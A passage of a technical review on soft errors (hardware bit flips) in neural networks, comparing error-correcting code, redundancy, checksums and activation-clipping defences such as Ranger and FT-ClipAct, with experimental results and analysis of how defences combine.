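# Clipped activations and fault-aware training as defences against soft errors in neural networks, and how they combine with fault-tolerant hardware and algorithms

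## Soft errors, and how defences against them can combine

A soft error is a temporary hardware fault that corrupts data without damaging the device. It is usually a bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or a 1 becomes a 0. High-energy particles from cosmic radiation cause some flips, and shrinking transistors and low operating voltages cause others, as *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains in describing a system for recovering from hardware failures during language model training. The next write to the affected cell erases the error, so engineers generally have to infer it from its effects.

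On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched down without command, and Airbus later recalled about 6,000 aircraft. Airbus concluded that a recent software release had left one of the flight-control computers vulnerable to bit flips, according to Daniels (2026) in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*. The official investigation was still open when that article appeared in May 2026. Airbus pointed to intense solar radiation as the cause, but *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar data centre (SIDC), calls a cosmic ray more plausible because no burst of solar protons was in progress that day.

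Neural networks run on chips with the same weakness. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights (stored numbers fixed by training), adds up the products and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. Small changes to these numbers seldom alter the final answer, and engineers long assumed that this tolerance was enough protection. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) revisit their 2017 experiments, which challenged that assumption. They used fault injection, which means deliberately corrupting values to measure the effect. A single flipped bit could change the output of two image classifiers of that period, AlexNet and NiN, though only about 0.3% to 1.6% of the injected faults did so.

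### From a flipped bit to a wrong answer

Suppose a classifier in a self-driving car receives a picture of a truck, and a particle strikes a latch, a small circuit that holds one bit between two steps of a calculation, in one of the chip's multiply-and-add units. The product comes out wrong, and so does the activation that depends on it. Each layer of a convolutional network slides a small grid of weights across the previous layer's output, so with a three-by-three grid, one bad activation reaches nine positions in every channel of the next layer and twenty-five in the layer after that. The correct values around the bad one outweigh it if it is of ordinary size, but not if it is enormous. The last layer computes a score for each class and the network picks the highest, so an enormous error can make it classify the truck as a bird. Li and colleagues use this misclassification to illustrate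 how a soft error could end in a collision.

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces such a flip through the instructions of a graphics processor (GPU) running a language model. One flipped bit changed a register's value from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷. A later instruction multiplied that number into another register, and the error kept spreading until the model's output was wrong.

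A fault can end in one of three ways. The system may mask it, leaving the output correct. It may cause a detected unrecoverable error (DUE), which is a crash, a reboot or a reported failure. Or it may cause silent data corruption (SDC), a wrong result with no warning. An SDC in a classifier may not matter, because the scores can shift without changing the top-ranked class. Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*, therefore call an SDC critical if it changes the network's decision and tolerable otherwise. Papers also differ in what they count as an SDC. Li and colleagues count a change in the top-ranked class, while Chai and colleagues count any difference in the generated text, so their SDC rates measure different things.

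### What a flip does to a number

How much harm a flip does depends mostly on which bit it hits. Many networks now use BF16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number *e*, and seven mantissa bits *m* that hold the fraction. For ordinary values the number is

x = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m

The number 0.5 has *e* = 126, or 01111110 in binary, and a mantissa of zero. The top exponent bit has weight 128, so flipping it raises *e* to 254 and turns 0.5 into 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Ko, Yeon and colleagues work through this case in *RangeGuard* (2026), which proposes checking value ranges inside a memory's error-correcting code. Flipping any other bit of 0.5 changes the value far less.

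| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Result | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | −1 |
| Top exponent bit (0 to 1) | 2¹²⁷ ≈ 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 2¹²⁸ |
| Second exponent bit (1 to 0) | 2⁻⁶⁵ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2⁻⁶⁴ |
| Lowest exponent bit (0 to 1) | 1.0 | 2 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | about 0.504 | about 1.008 |

A mantissa flip changes a value by at most half its size, and even if all seven mantissa bits flip together, the change is smaller than the value. A sign flip negates the number, so the error is exactly twice its magnitude. Exponent flips can cause much larger errors, because flipping the bit of weight 2ᵖ multiplies or divides the value by 2 raised to the power 2ᵖ.

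The direction of a flip also matters. An exponent flip from 1 to 0 shrinks the value towards zero, so the error cannot exceed the original magnitude, while a flip from 0 to 1 makes the value grow. Every BF16 number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in its top exponent bit. Most numbers inside a trained network are small, so flipping that bit usually enlarges the value. For magnitudes from 1 up to 2, the flip fills the exponent with ones, and the result is infinity or NaN ("not a number", the code for an undefined result).

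Experiments confirm the arithmetic. When Ko and colleagues injected errors into one bit position at a time in a small language model, sign and mantissa flips did no significant harm until the error rate reached one bit in 100,000, while exponent flips caused failures at error rates millions of times lower. Chai and colleagues, working with 32-bit registers, found that a flip in the top exponent bit produced an SDC in 23.4% of runs for GPT2 and 24.2% for Llama 3.2, against less than 1% for the low-order bits. The dangerous flips are therefore mostly those that produce extremely large numbers, which are easy to recognise.

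### Where faults strike, and how researchers count them

A bit flip in a stored weight affects every calculation that uses it until the weight is rewritten, whereas a flip in a computation corrupts one intermediate result. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, compared the two in three language models, with one flip per run. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, average accuracy without faults was 42.43%. A computation fault while the model read the prompt lowered it to 40.18%, and a weight fault at the same stage lowered it to 38.23% because the faulty weight kept affecting every later word. Persistence matters less when the answer is a single token (a word or piece of a word). On PIQA, a multiple-choice test of physical common sense, a computation fault during the first output token lowered accuracy from 77.58% to 74.32%, while a weight fault lowered it only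 to 77.20%.

Control logic decides which instructions run, in what order and on which data, so a fault there can corrupt many values at once. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues describe how a single fault in a GPU's scheduler can corrupt a group of 32 threads. In radiation experiments, whole rows, columns and blocks of a layer's output have come out wrong. Tung, Huang and colleagues at NVIDIA simulated a data-centre GPU gate by gate in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). Faults in the GPU's control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one processor core, while faults in the arithmetic units typically corrupted less.

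The same simulation suggests that it is risky to assume a fault will flip one bit and produce a huge number. About half of the corrupted outputs were zero, which an upper limit on activations cannot catch. Infinities and NaNs made up 1.01%, and fewer than 40% of the remaining corruptions involved a single bit. However, the result does not transfer directly to soft errors, because Tung and colleagues injected permanent faults, in which a wire stays stuck at 0 or 1.

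Faults can also corrupt memory addresses. Of 200 SDCs that Chai and colleagues examined, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong addresses, such as when the program wrote a correct value to the wrong place. An illegal address crashes the program, after which no defence inside the network can help.

Some researchers inject a fixed number of flips, as in these experiments. Others set a bit error rate (BER), the fraction of bits flipped, and let the number of flips vary. Fixing the number shows how damage accumulates. In the runs by Chai and colleagues, one fault led to an SDC or a DUE 21.7% of the time, and eight faults did so 85.6% of the time. Eight independent chances of 21.7% would give 85.9%, so the faults hardly seem to have interacted. But as the number of faults rose, crashes came to make up most of the failures, possibly because a program that has crashed can no longer return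 a wrong answer.

A BER is closer to how engineers describe hardware, but the mean accuracy at a given BER can hide rare, severe failures. Ko and colleagues ran Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights and computed about 156 billion activations in each trial, with flips confined to the top exponent bit. At a BER of 10⁻¹¹, a trial contained about 1.5 flips on average, and 10 of 100 trials fell to nearly the accuracy of random guessing. At 10⁻¹², the average was 0.15 flips, so only about 14 trials in 100 should have contained any, but the accuracy of one trial still collapsed.

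Error rates from different experiments are also hard to compare, because some researchers count the bits of memory, some the bits of each neuron's output, and some the bits of every addition and multiplication. In *Exploring Winograd Convolution for Cost-effective Neural Network Fault Tolerance*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested two image classifiers, counting neuron bits and then operation bits. For the same loss of accuracy, the rate per neuron bit was roughly 1,400 to 1,600 times the rate per operation bit, mostly because the networks performed over a thousand operations for each neuron output.

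### The defences

Architectural fault tolerance is protection that comes from the hardware or the way a computation is organised, rather than from the trained model. Its three main forms here are error-correcting code, triple modular redundancy and algorithm-based fault tolerance.

Error-correcting code (ECC) stores check bits next to the data. Each check bit records whether some subset of the data bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. On every read, the memory controller recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. The pattern of mismatches depends only on which bits flipped, so if a single bit is wrong, the controller can identify it and flip it back. The most common version, SEC-DED, corrects any one flipped bit in a block and detects, but cannot correct, any two. Current GPU memories use 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data, or 6.25% extra storage. Server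 memory can need more. *Cerberus* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts the extra storage at about 32.8% for a typical DDR5 system, which has ECC both inside the memory chips and at the controller.

Recent NVIDIA GPUs have SEC-DED ECC in their caches and main memory, but not in the units that add and multiply. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analysed errors logged on a machine with 1,168 GPUs between January 2022 and May 2024, and found memory over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware. That figure includes the benefit of ECC, since the logs omit the single-bit errors that ECC corrected, and it covers hardware errors of every origin, not only soft errors. Still, it fits Li and colleagues' point that in specialised chips for neural networks, the latches between the arithmetic units become the weak spot once ECC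 covers the buffers.

Triple modular redundancy (TMR) performs a computation three times and takes the majority result, so if a soft error corrupts one copy, the other two outvote it. Aircraft designers rely on TMR because it works for any computation, but it cannot correct a fault in an input that all three copies share. Xue and colleagues put the extra computation at more than 200%. Running two copies doubles the original computation and is enough to detect an error, but not to show which copy is right. Designers can reduce the overhead by protecting only the most sensitive parts. Li and colleagues report that triplicating a latch takes 3.5 times the area, while mixing lighter and heavier protection according to how much each bit matters cut the latches' failure rate a hundredfold for about 20% more latch area.

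Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) checks matrix multiplications, which take up most of a neural network's computing time. If C = AB, then adding up the rows of A and multiplying the result by B must give the same numbers as adding up the rows of C. For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), then C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The rows of A add up to (4, 6), and multiplying that by B gives the checksum (62, 72), which matches the column totals of C. If a bit flip turns the 50 into 114, the second column total becomes 136 instead of 72, and a similar check on the row totals shows that the error is in the second row. Subtracting the difference of 64 from the entry where that row and column meet restores the 50.

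Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the usual method takes about n³ multiplications and the checksum only about n², so the relative overhead falls as the matrices grow. Xue and colleagues call the detection step lightweight, with correction taking more computation but needed only after an error. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues consider the overhead prohibitive for complex networks, and object that the method uses computation to repair tolerable errors as well as critical ones. The check covers matrix multiplication but not the other steps between layers. It also misses a weight that was already corrupt when its checksum was computed, because the result and the checksum are then both based on the wrong value.

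Range restriction keeps activations within set limits, which engineers usually measure on fault-free data. The upper limit is called the clipping threshold, and the network either caps activations above it or sets them to zero.

Fault-aware training injects faults while a network trains or retrains, so that the network learns to give correct outputs despite them. The finished network can run as fast as before, but Xue and colleagues point out that each new fault scenario requires retraining, which takes considerable computation.

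### What it means for two defences to combine

Engineers who already have ECC will want to know how much clipping adds, and they can't learn this from testing clipping alone. The useful measure is the residual fraction, which is the share of critical errors that remains with a defence in place or, in experiments that report accuracy, the share of lost accuracy that remains. Suppose defence A alone leaves a fraction *a*, defence B alone leaves *b*, and the two together leave *c*. The labels below are working definitions, not standard terms.

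- The defences are **independent** if c = ab. B removes the same share of what A missed as it removes of everything.
- They are **redundant** if c = min(a, b). The pair does no better than the stronger defence alone.
- They are **complementary** if c is below ab. B is especially good at what A misses.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose 100 soft errors would each change a network's decision, 60 of them from memory and 40 from computation. ECC removes all 60 memory errors and no computation errors, so a = 0.4. We then add one of three hypothetical clipping schemes.

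| Clipping removes | Left by clipping alone | ab | Left by both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of each kind | 20 (b = 0.2) | 0.08 | 8 (c = 0.08) | Independent |
| All 60 memory errors and 10 computation errors | 30 (b = 0.3) | 0.12 | 30 (c = 0.3) | Redundant |
| 30 computation errors only | 70 (b = 0.7) | 0.28 | 10 (c = 0.1) | Complementary |

Tested alone, the last scheme looks by far the worst, since it leaves 70 errors where the middle one leaves 30. On a machine with ECC, the last scheme does better, leaving 10 errors while the middle one still leaves 30. Whether a defence is redundant also depends on what is already in place. In the middle row, adding ECC to clipping removes no further errors, but adding clipping to ECC reduces the total from 40 to 30.

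The defences partly overlap if *c* is between ab and min(a, b), and one interferes with the other if *c* is above min(a, b). Kim and colleagues describe such interference in memory. SEC-DED at the memory controller detects every double-bit error that reaches it. But if the memory chip has a simpler code that can correct only single-bit errors, that code turns about 45% of double-bit errors into triple-bit errors by "correcting" a third bit that was fine. In about 55% of those cases, the controller then mistakes the triple-bit error for a single-bit one and miscorrects it. By these figures, which come from earlier work, about a quarter of the double-bit errors that the controller alone would have caught become silent. The DDR5 memory standard now limits the damage by confining any wrong correction to a small region.

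Measuring *c* properly takes four runs on the same faults: with neither defence, with each one alone, and with both. The mix of faults also has to suit the question. If researchers inject faults only into computations, ECC has nothing to correct, so *a* equals 1. Then ab and min(a, b) are equal, and the researchers cannot tell whether the defences are independent or redundant.

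## Ranger: keeping activations within the range seen before deployment

Attackers can flip memory bits too, and one early proposal to cap activations came from research on such attacks. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) studied Rowhammer, in which a program accesses rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in the row between them. They simulated single flips in the stored weights of 19 image classifiers. In 18 of them, 40% to 51% of the weights contained a bit whose flip reduced the network's accuracy by more than a tenth.

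The exception was a network in which 99% of the weights were vulnerable. It differed from related networks only in its activation function, the formula each layer applies to its sums before passing them on. The usual choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and passes positive ones unchanged, however large. The vulnerable network used a variant that also lets negative values through. If blocking huge negative values halves the number of vulnerable weights, blocking huge positive values as well should reduce it further.

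Hong and colleagues tried two such functions: ReLU6, which caps values at 6, and Tanh, which limits them to between −1 and 1. In a small network for reading handwritten digits, training with ReLU6 lowered the share of vulnerable weights from 50.2% to 1.4%, and training with Tanh lowered it to 2.3%. Larger networks take long to retrain, so they added ReLU6 to an already trained AlexNet without retraining it. The vulnerable share fell from 47.3% to 2.8%, but accuracy without any faults fell from 56.5% to 39.8%, presumably because many of AlexNet's normal activations are well above 6.

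They then capped each layer's activations at the largest value they had observed in that layer on fault-free data. AlexNet kept its full accuracy, and 5.3% of its weights remained vulnerable. In VGG16, a deeper classifier, the share of vulnerable weights fell from 41.1% to 12.1%, again with no loss of accuracy.

*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) presents Ranger, which is close to this last version but was designed for faults in computation rather than in stored weights. Ranger also takes its caps from fault-free data, but applies them at more points in the network.

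### Why a harmful fault has to be large

The reasoning behind Ranger comes from *BinFI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), a tool for finding the bits in a network that would change the network's output if flipped. That reasoning relies on monotonicity. A function is monotonic if its output never falls, or never rises, as its input increases.

Suppose a fault adds an error *x* to one activation. The next layer multiplies that activation by a weight *w*, so the error becomes *xw*, and a larger *x* gives an error at least as large. ReLU, average pooling and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small group, all preserve this order. Softmax, which turns the final scores into probabilities, is monotonic in each class's own score. A chain of monotonic functions is also monotonic, so if an error of 1,000 at some point leaves the network's answer unchanged, an error of 10 at the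 same point and in the same direction will too. A fault can therefore cause a large deviation at the output only if it causes a large deviation where it occurs.

Real networks satisfy this only approximately, because an error can take two paths that later meet and partly cancel. *BinFI* gives an example in which the effect of an error *x* is

f(x) = 100 · max(x − 1, 0) − max(x, 0)

An error of 1 changes the output by −1, an error of 1.01 changes it by −0.01, and an error of 3 changes it by 197. Residual networks such as ResNet, which add a block's input back to its output, contain paths of this kind. A few components are not monotonic, including the Swish activation function and a normalisation step in the original AlexNet.

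The tool relies on approximate monotonicity to search for the boundary between harmful and harmless bits instead of testing every bit. It found 99.56% of the critical bits with about a fifth of the work of an exhaustive test, and 99.63% of the bits it flagged were critical.

Monotonicity shows only that an error of 10 is no worse than an error of 1,000, not that it is harmless. Chen and colleagues therefore also rely on the empirical fact that trained networks tolerate small errors. If the correct value lies within the cap, lowering a faulty value to the cap always brings it closer to the correct one, and the remaining error may be small enough for the network to tolerate.

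The network can then continue without running the input again. Li and colleagues had already proposed treating unusually large values as a sign of a fault, but a system that only detects faults has to rerun the input to get the right answer. In one of the Ranger experiments, a fault changed a car's steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°. With the caps in place, the same fault produced 156.91°.

### Setting the caps and placing them

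Ranger needs a lower and an upper limit for each activation function. Tanh has limits built in. For ReLU the lower limit is zero, and Chen and colleagues found the upper one by running a random 20% of the training data through the network and recording the largest value at each layer. For VGG16 this took 186,056 images and about an hour of computing. The maxima settled quickly as the sample grew, so a larger sample would have changed them little.

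A program then goes through the network's operations in order. Wherever it finds an activation function, it inserts a step that replaces any value above the upper limit with that limit, and any value below the lower limit with the lower one. It then looks at the next operation:

- If this is max pooling, average pooling or reshaping, the program applies the same limits to its output. None of these operations can produce a number larger than the largest one it receives.
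- If it joins the outputs of two activation functions (concatenation), the program uses the smaller of the two lower limits and the larger of the two upper ones.
- If it is a convolution, the program adds no limit, because a convolution adds up many products and can legitimately produce larger numbers than it receives. The next cap comes at the next activation function.

An example from the paper shows why the extra caps matter. Suppose a ReLU with a cap of 10 feeds a max-pooling step, which feeds a convolution and then another ReLU with a cap of 1,000. The pooling step should output 2, and for simplicity the convolution copies its input into each of its *n* output channels. A fault in the pooling step adds 1,024, so the output becomes 1,026. If only the ReLUs have caps, the convolution copies 1,026 into all *n* channels, and the second ReLU trims each copy to 1,000, which is still 998 too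 high. If the pooling step inherits the cap of 10 from the ReLU before it, the convolution receives 10, and each copy is only 8 too high.

In the same example, a fault that turned the 2 into a 9 or a 0 would pass every cap, so the method would not correct it.

The caps, drawn from training data, hardly ever cut off legitimate values in new data. When Chen and colleagues ran VGG16 on images they had not used for profiling, values exceeded the caps in 5 of 50,000 cases. Without faults, none of the eight networks they tested lost accuracy, and one, SqueezeNet, gained 0.004 percentage points.

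### What the experiments found

Six of the eight networks were image classifiers, ranging from LeNet, which reads handwritten digits, to VGG16, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, which sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The other two, Nvidia's Dave model and one from the driving-software company Comma.ai, take a picture of the road and output a steering angle.

For each network, Chen and colleagues chose 10 inputs that it handled correctly. They ran 5,000 fault injections, or 3,000 for the three largest classifiers, each flipping one random bit in the output of one operation. For classifiers, they counted a wrong class as an SDC, so every classifier SDC in these figures is critical. For the steering models, they counted an SDC when the angle was off by more than a threshold, which they set at 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees.

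| Networks | SDC rate without Ranger | SDC rate with Ranger | Residual fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six classifiers (average) | 14.92% | 0.44% | 2.9% |
| Comma.ai steering model | 24.98% | 0.49% | 2.0% |
| Dave steering model | 20.42% | 7.35% | 36% |
| All eight, with 16-bit numbers | 15.11% | 0.93% | 6.2% |

In LeNet, the SDC rate fell from about 20% to zero. The Comma.ai model no longer made any errors above 120 degrees.

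The error bars on these rates are at most about 1.5 percentage points either way, but they reflect the number of injections. The experiments used ten inputs per network, too few to show much about how the result would vary from one picture to another. They also used fixed-point numbers, in which flipping a given bit always changes the value by the same power of two, so they did not cover the infinities, NaNs and far larger errors that flips in floating-point numbers can cause.

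Ranger added 0.53% to the number of arithmetic operations on average, and the running time rose by about 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds per input. *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs* (2025), from the Polytechnic University of Turin, measured a slowdown of up to 7.54% for Ranger on networks built for small devices. Even the larger slowdown is modest for a self-driving car. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that such a car has 33 milliseconds to process each frame, of which an object detector current in 2020 already took 25.5, leaving room for an overhead of just under 30%. Triple modular redundancy would exceed that limit unless the designers added hardware to run the copies in parallel.

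The paper also compares Ranger with two lower-overhead alternatives, but neither comparison is conclusive. Replacing ReLU with Tanh, as Hong and colleagues had suggested, removed 31.54% of SDCs across five networks, whereas Ranger removed 97.05% across the six classifiers. The replacement did not help networks that already used Tanh, and it could not stop faults that struck after the activation function. Hong and colleagues had also tried capping activations at each layer's observed maximum, but the comparison leaves this out, so it does not show how much Ranger's additional caps contribute.

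Chen and colleagues also compared Ranger with algorithm-based fault tolerance, the checksum method, which they estimated covers only about 30% of SDCs. They based the estimate on the share of their injected faults that fell in convolution layers. They injected faults into the outputs of operations, so a ReLU output apparently counted as much as a convolution output, which takes far more arithmetic to compute. In a real chip, as Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues point out, a fault is most likely to strike during a convolution because most of the computing happens there. The estimate therefore probably understates how much checksums cover. It also suggests combining the two methods, with checksums protecting the convolutions and caps protecting the steps between them, but Chen and colleagues did not test Ranger together with checksums or any other defence.

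### Why the Dave model gained least

Ranger left 36% of the Dave model's SDCs in place, against 2% for the Comma.ai model, although both models output a steering angle. Chen and colleagues trace the difference to the last step. Ranger leaves small errors for the network to tolerate, but the Dave model magnifies them at the end. It converts its final number to an angle in radians using the arctangent function, which is very steep near zero. If the final number should be 0 and a leftover error makes it 1, the arctangent gives an angle of 45 degrees. The Comma.ai model outputs degrees directly, so the same error would change its angle by one degree.

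To check this, they trained a new Dave model that outputs degrees. Without faults, its average steering error was 2.65 degrees, compared with 3.15 for the original model. With Ranger in place, 2.23% of faults led to errors above 120 degrees, down from 4.01% in the original model.

The paper's headline result, that Ranger lowers the SDC rate of the steering models from 23.76% to 2.49%, seems to use the retrained Dave model. The unprotected rates of that model (22.54%) and the Comma.ai model (24.98%) average exactly 23.76%, whereas averaging Comma.ai with the original Dave model gives 22.70% without Ranger and 3.92% with it. If the headline result does use the retrained model, Ranger left that model with an SDC rate of about 4.5%, or a fifth of its original SDCs. This is better than the 36% left in the original Dave model, but still far more than in any other network whose figures the paper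 gives separately.

Chen and colleagues also tested tighter caps on the retrained model. They set the caps at the value that 99.9%, 99% or 98% of the sampled activations stayed below, instead of at the largest activation in the sample. Tighter caps catch more faults but also clip some correct values in normal operation. The table gives the steering error without faults.

| Cap | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
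|---|---|---|
| Largest value seen | 2.651° | 6.069° |
| 99.9th percentile | 2.883° | 8.572° |
| 99th percentile | 4.077° | 12.370° |
| 98th percentile | 4.884° | 13.940° |

Moving the cap to the 99.9th percentile cut the share of faults that caused errors above 120 degrees from 2.23% to 0.27%. Averaged over the four thresholds, the SDC rate fell to 2.9%. The tighter cap also raised the average error by 9% and the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, by 41%. The paper describes this loss of accuracy as marginal, but the larger rise in root-mean-square error means that the cap must have made some frames much worse while most barely changed.

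Whether the tighter cap is worthwhile depends on how often faults occur. The SDC rates apply only once a fault has reached the software, which is rare, whereas the tighter cap worsens steering on every frame the car processes. A cap at the 99.9th percentile gives about two fewer extreme steering errors per 100 faults, and few cars would have enough soft errors for that to make up for this. The tighter cap could be worthwhile where faults are far more common, and the paper suggests tighter caps for systems that are especially prone to them.

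### Protection that the result presupposes

Chen and colleagues inject no faults into the main memory, caches or registers, which they assume ECC or parity bits protect. They also leave out the control logic because it takes up little of the chip's area, although faults there can corrupt many values at once. They exclude the network's last layer because no later layer can absorb an error before it reaches the final answer, and capping the last layer's values did not help. They suggest computing this layer twice instead, since in VGG16 it holds only 0.0047% of the values that a fault could hit.

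The residual fraction of 2.9% therefore applies to a machine that already has ECC and some separate protection for the last layer. Ranger leaves that fraction of the errors that those defences don't cover. The figure is useful to an engineer who has ECC, but it doesn't show how well Ranger would work without ECC, or whether it would catch the memory errors that ECC misses.

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), including Pattabiraman, one of Ranger's designers, dropped the assumption in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They note that ECC is not always available because of its overhead. They tested ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet with 32-bit floating-point numbers, flipping sign and exponent bits in either the stored weights or the layer outputs. Ten flips per image made the unprotected networks misclassify at least 32% of images when the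 flips hit layer outputs, and at least 50% when they hit weights.

Ranger worked well against faults in layer outputs, except in AlexNet. It was much weaker against faults in weights, particularly in VGG-16 and AlexNet, but setting out-of-range values to zero instead of capping them reduced the SDC rate to about 1% or less in all three networks.

With one random flip per image and no protection, at least 98.9% of the SDCs came with an activation outside its profiled range, so undetected faults don't explain the weak result. The figure strongly supports the idea that harmful faults are large, and it comes from floating-point networks, which the original experiments had not covered. Capping falls short because a flipped weight is used at every position of a feature map, the grid of activations that one set of weights produces, and can push a large part of the map out of range at once. Ranger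 then sets all those activations to the same maximum. A single activation at its maximum is a small disturbance, but a whole region at its maximum acts as an overwhelmingly strong signal for a feature that may not be in the picture. The size of the caps may also have contributed. They ranged from about 1 to 45 in ResNet-50, which Ranger protected best, but reached 170 in AlexNet and 360 in VGG-16.

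With floating-point numbers, a fault can also make a layer produce an infinity or a NaN, a problem that did not arise in the original experiments. Geissler and colleagues recorded a detected unrecoverable error whenever this happened. With ten weight faults, it happened in 22% of runs for VGG-16 and 26% for AlexNet, and no form of range restriction reduced those rates. A car with a backup system could respond to such an error because it is detected, but the network itself produces no usable output.

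### Several flips at once

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues argue that Ranger's low SDC rate reflects an easy test, since they say its designers validated it only with simulated single-bit flips. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) warns more generally that software fault injection with one or two flipped bits may be too simplistic to give realistic results.

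Chen and colleagues also tested Ranger with two to five bit flips per run, each in a different randomly chosen value, in two classifiers and the two steering models. In the classifiers, Ranger lowered the average SDC rate from 47.55% to 0.87%, leaving 1.8% of the SDCs, and the rate with Ranger stayed roughly level as the number of flips grew. In the steering models, the average rate fell from 58.38% to 6.97%, leaving 12% of the SDCs, and the rate with Ranger rose with each additional flip. A classifier can absorb several small leftover errors because it only needs the right class to keep the highest score, whereas a steering model has to output an accurate number, and the errors add up.

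But this experiment does not address a stronger version of the objection. Its five flips were scattered across a network with millions of activations, which is very different from the corrupted rows, columns and blocks seen under radiation. The closest evidence is the weight-fault experiment by Geissler and colleagues, where capping did worst and many neighbouring activations also went wrong together.

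Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, compared two ways of injecting faults. They either flipped bits in the network's weights and layer outputs, as most earlier studies had done, or corrupted the GPU's instructions while the network ran, so that errors spread through the calculation as they would on real hardware. The table gives accuracy at their higher error rate, 10⁻⁵, with faults in either the layer outputs or the GPU's arithmetic units.

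| Network | Layer outputs, unprotected | Layer outputs, with Ranger | Arithmetic units, unprotected | Arithmetic units, with Ranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 75.12% | 93.55% | 86.20% | 91.42% |
| MobileNetV2 | 67.36% | 68.08% | 34.32% | 68.47% |
| ResNet-18 | 73.99% | 80.37% | 67.27% | 42.53% |

Ranger doubled MobileNetV2's accuracy under the more realistic faults, after barely helping it under the simpler ones. In ResNet-18, however, the damage was much worse with Ranger than with no protection. At a tenth of the error rate, Ranger improved ResNet-18's accuracy slightly, from 80.28% to 81.95%, so the harm appeared only when the faulty unit produced many errors. These were permanent faults, which corrupt the calculation repeatedly during a single run, whereas a soft error in an arithmetic unit does so only once. The ResNet-18 figures are therefore a poor guide to how often Ranger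 would fail against soft errors, but they show that capping can make the damage worse when a fault corrupts many values.

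## FT-ClipAct and its successors: choosing the clipping threshold

Ranger caps activations at the largest values seen in profiling. *FT-ClipAct* (Hoang, Hanif and Shafique, 2019) instead sets activations above a threshold to zero, and it searches for that threshold, which may lie well below the profiled maximum. It targets faults in stored weights, which Ranger's designers left to ECC.

### Searching for the threshold

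For an activation *x* and a threshold *T*, the clipped function is

f(x) = x if 0 ≤ x ≤ T, and f(x) = 0 otherwise

Up to *T* it is identical to ReLU. Each layer has its own *T*.

To compare thresholds, Hoang and colleagues inject faults into the weights at several fault rates, plot accuracy against fault rate and measure the area under the curve (AUC). If A(r, T) is the accuracy at fault rate *r*, then

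AUC(T) = ∫ A(r, T) dr

over the range of rates tested. A threshold so low that it damages normal operation loses area at every rate, so the measure penalises it without a separate test. The result does depend on the range of rates. On a linear axis from 0 to 10⁻⁵, nine-tenths of the width lies above 10⁻⁶, so performance under heavy damage would dominate the choice.

The search begins with the interval between zero and the layer's profiled maximum. The program tries several thresholds, computes the area for each, and repeats the process on the part of the interval around the best one. This works if the area rises to a single peak and then falls, which is the shape Hoang and colleagues found.

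The peak lies below the profiled maximum because that maximum is a single extreme activation, and few correct values come near it. Lowering the threshold slightly therefore removes more faulty values and hardly any correct ones. Lowering it further removes the layer's strongest correct activations, which mark the features it has detected most clearly, so accuracy falls even without faults.

Hoang and colleagues tested the method on an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 72.8% without faults. At a fault rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, accuracy fell to 51.16% in the unprotected network and to 69.36% in the clipped one, so the clipped network lost about 16% as much accuracy as the unprotected one.

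On a machine with ECC, clipping would add almost no protection against the same faults. *Cost-Effective Fault Tolerance for CNNs Using Parameter Vulnerability Based Hardening and Pruning* (Ahmadilivani, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) uses an AlexNet with 21.6 million 32-bit parameters, so a fault rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ flips about 346 bits. If the flips are independent, two would land in the same SEC-DED block (256 data bits and 16 check bits) in only about one trial in 40. ECC would correct every other flip. But at a rate of 10⁻⁴, about 1,000 blocks would contain two or more flips, and clipping could still help.

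The search is also slow, because each step needs a new round of fault injection. For this reason, Ahmadilivani (2025), in *Assessment and Enhancement of Hardware Reliability for Deep Neural Networks*, ran it on only 1,000 images per dataset. The resulting thresholds lowered fault-free accuracy by 0.9 to 4.69 percentage points in six combinations of network and dataset, compared with at most 0.15 points for thresholds set at each layer's profiled maximum. A larger sample might have produced better thresholds.

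One way to avoid this loss is to zero faulty values but keep the threshold at the largest activation seen in training. *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) does this with ReLUMax, an activation function that records its largest output during training and later sets anything above it to zero.

### Capping or zeroing

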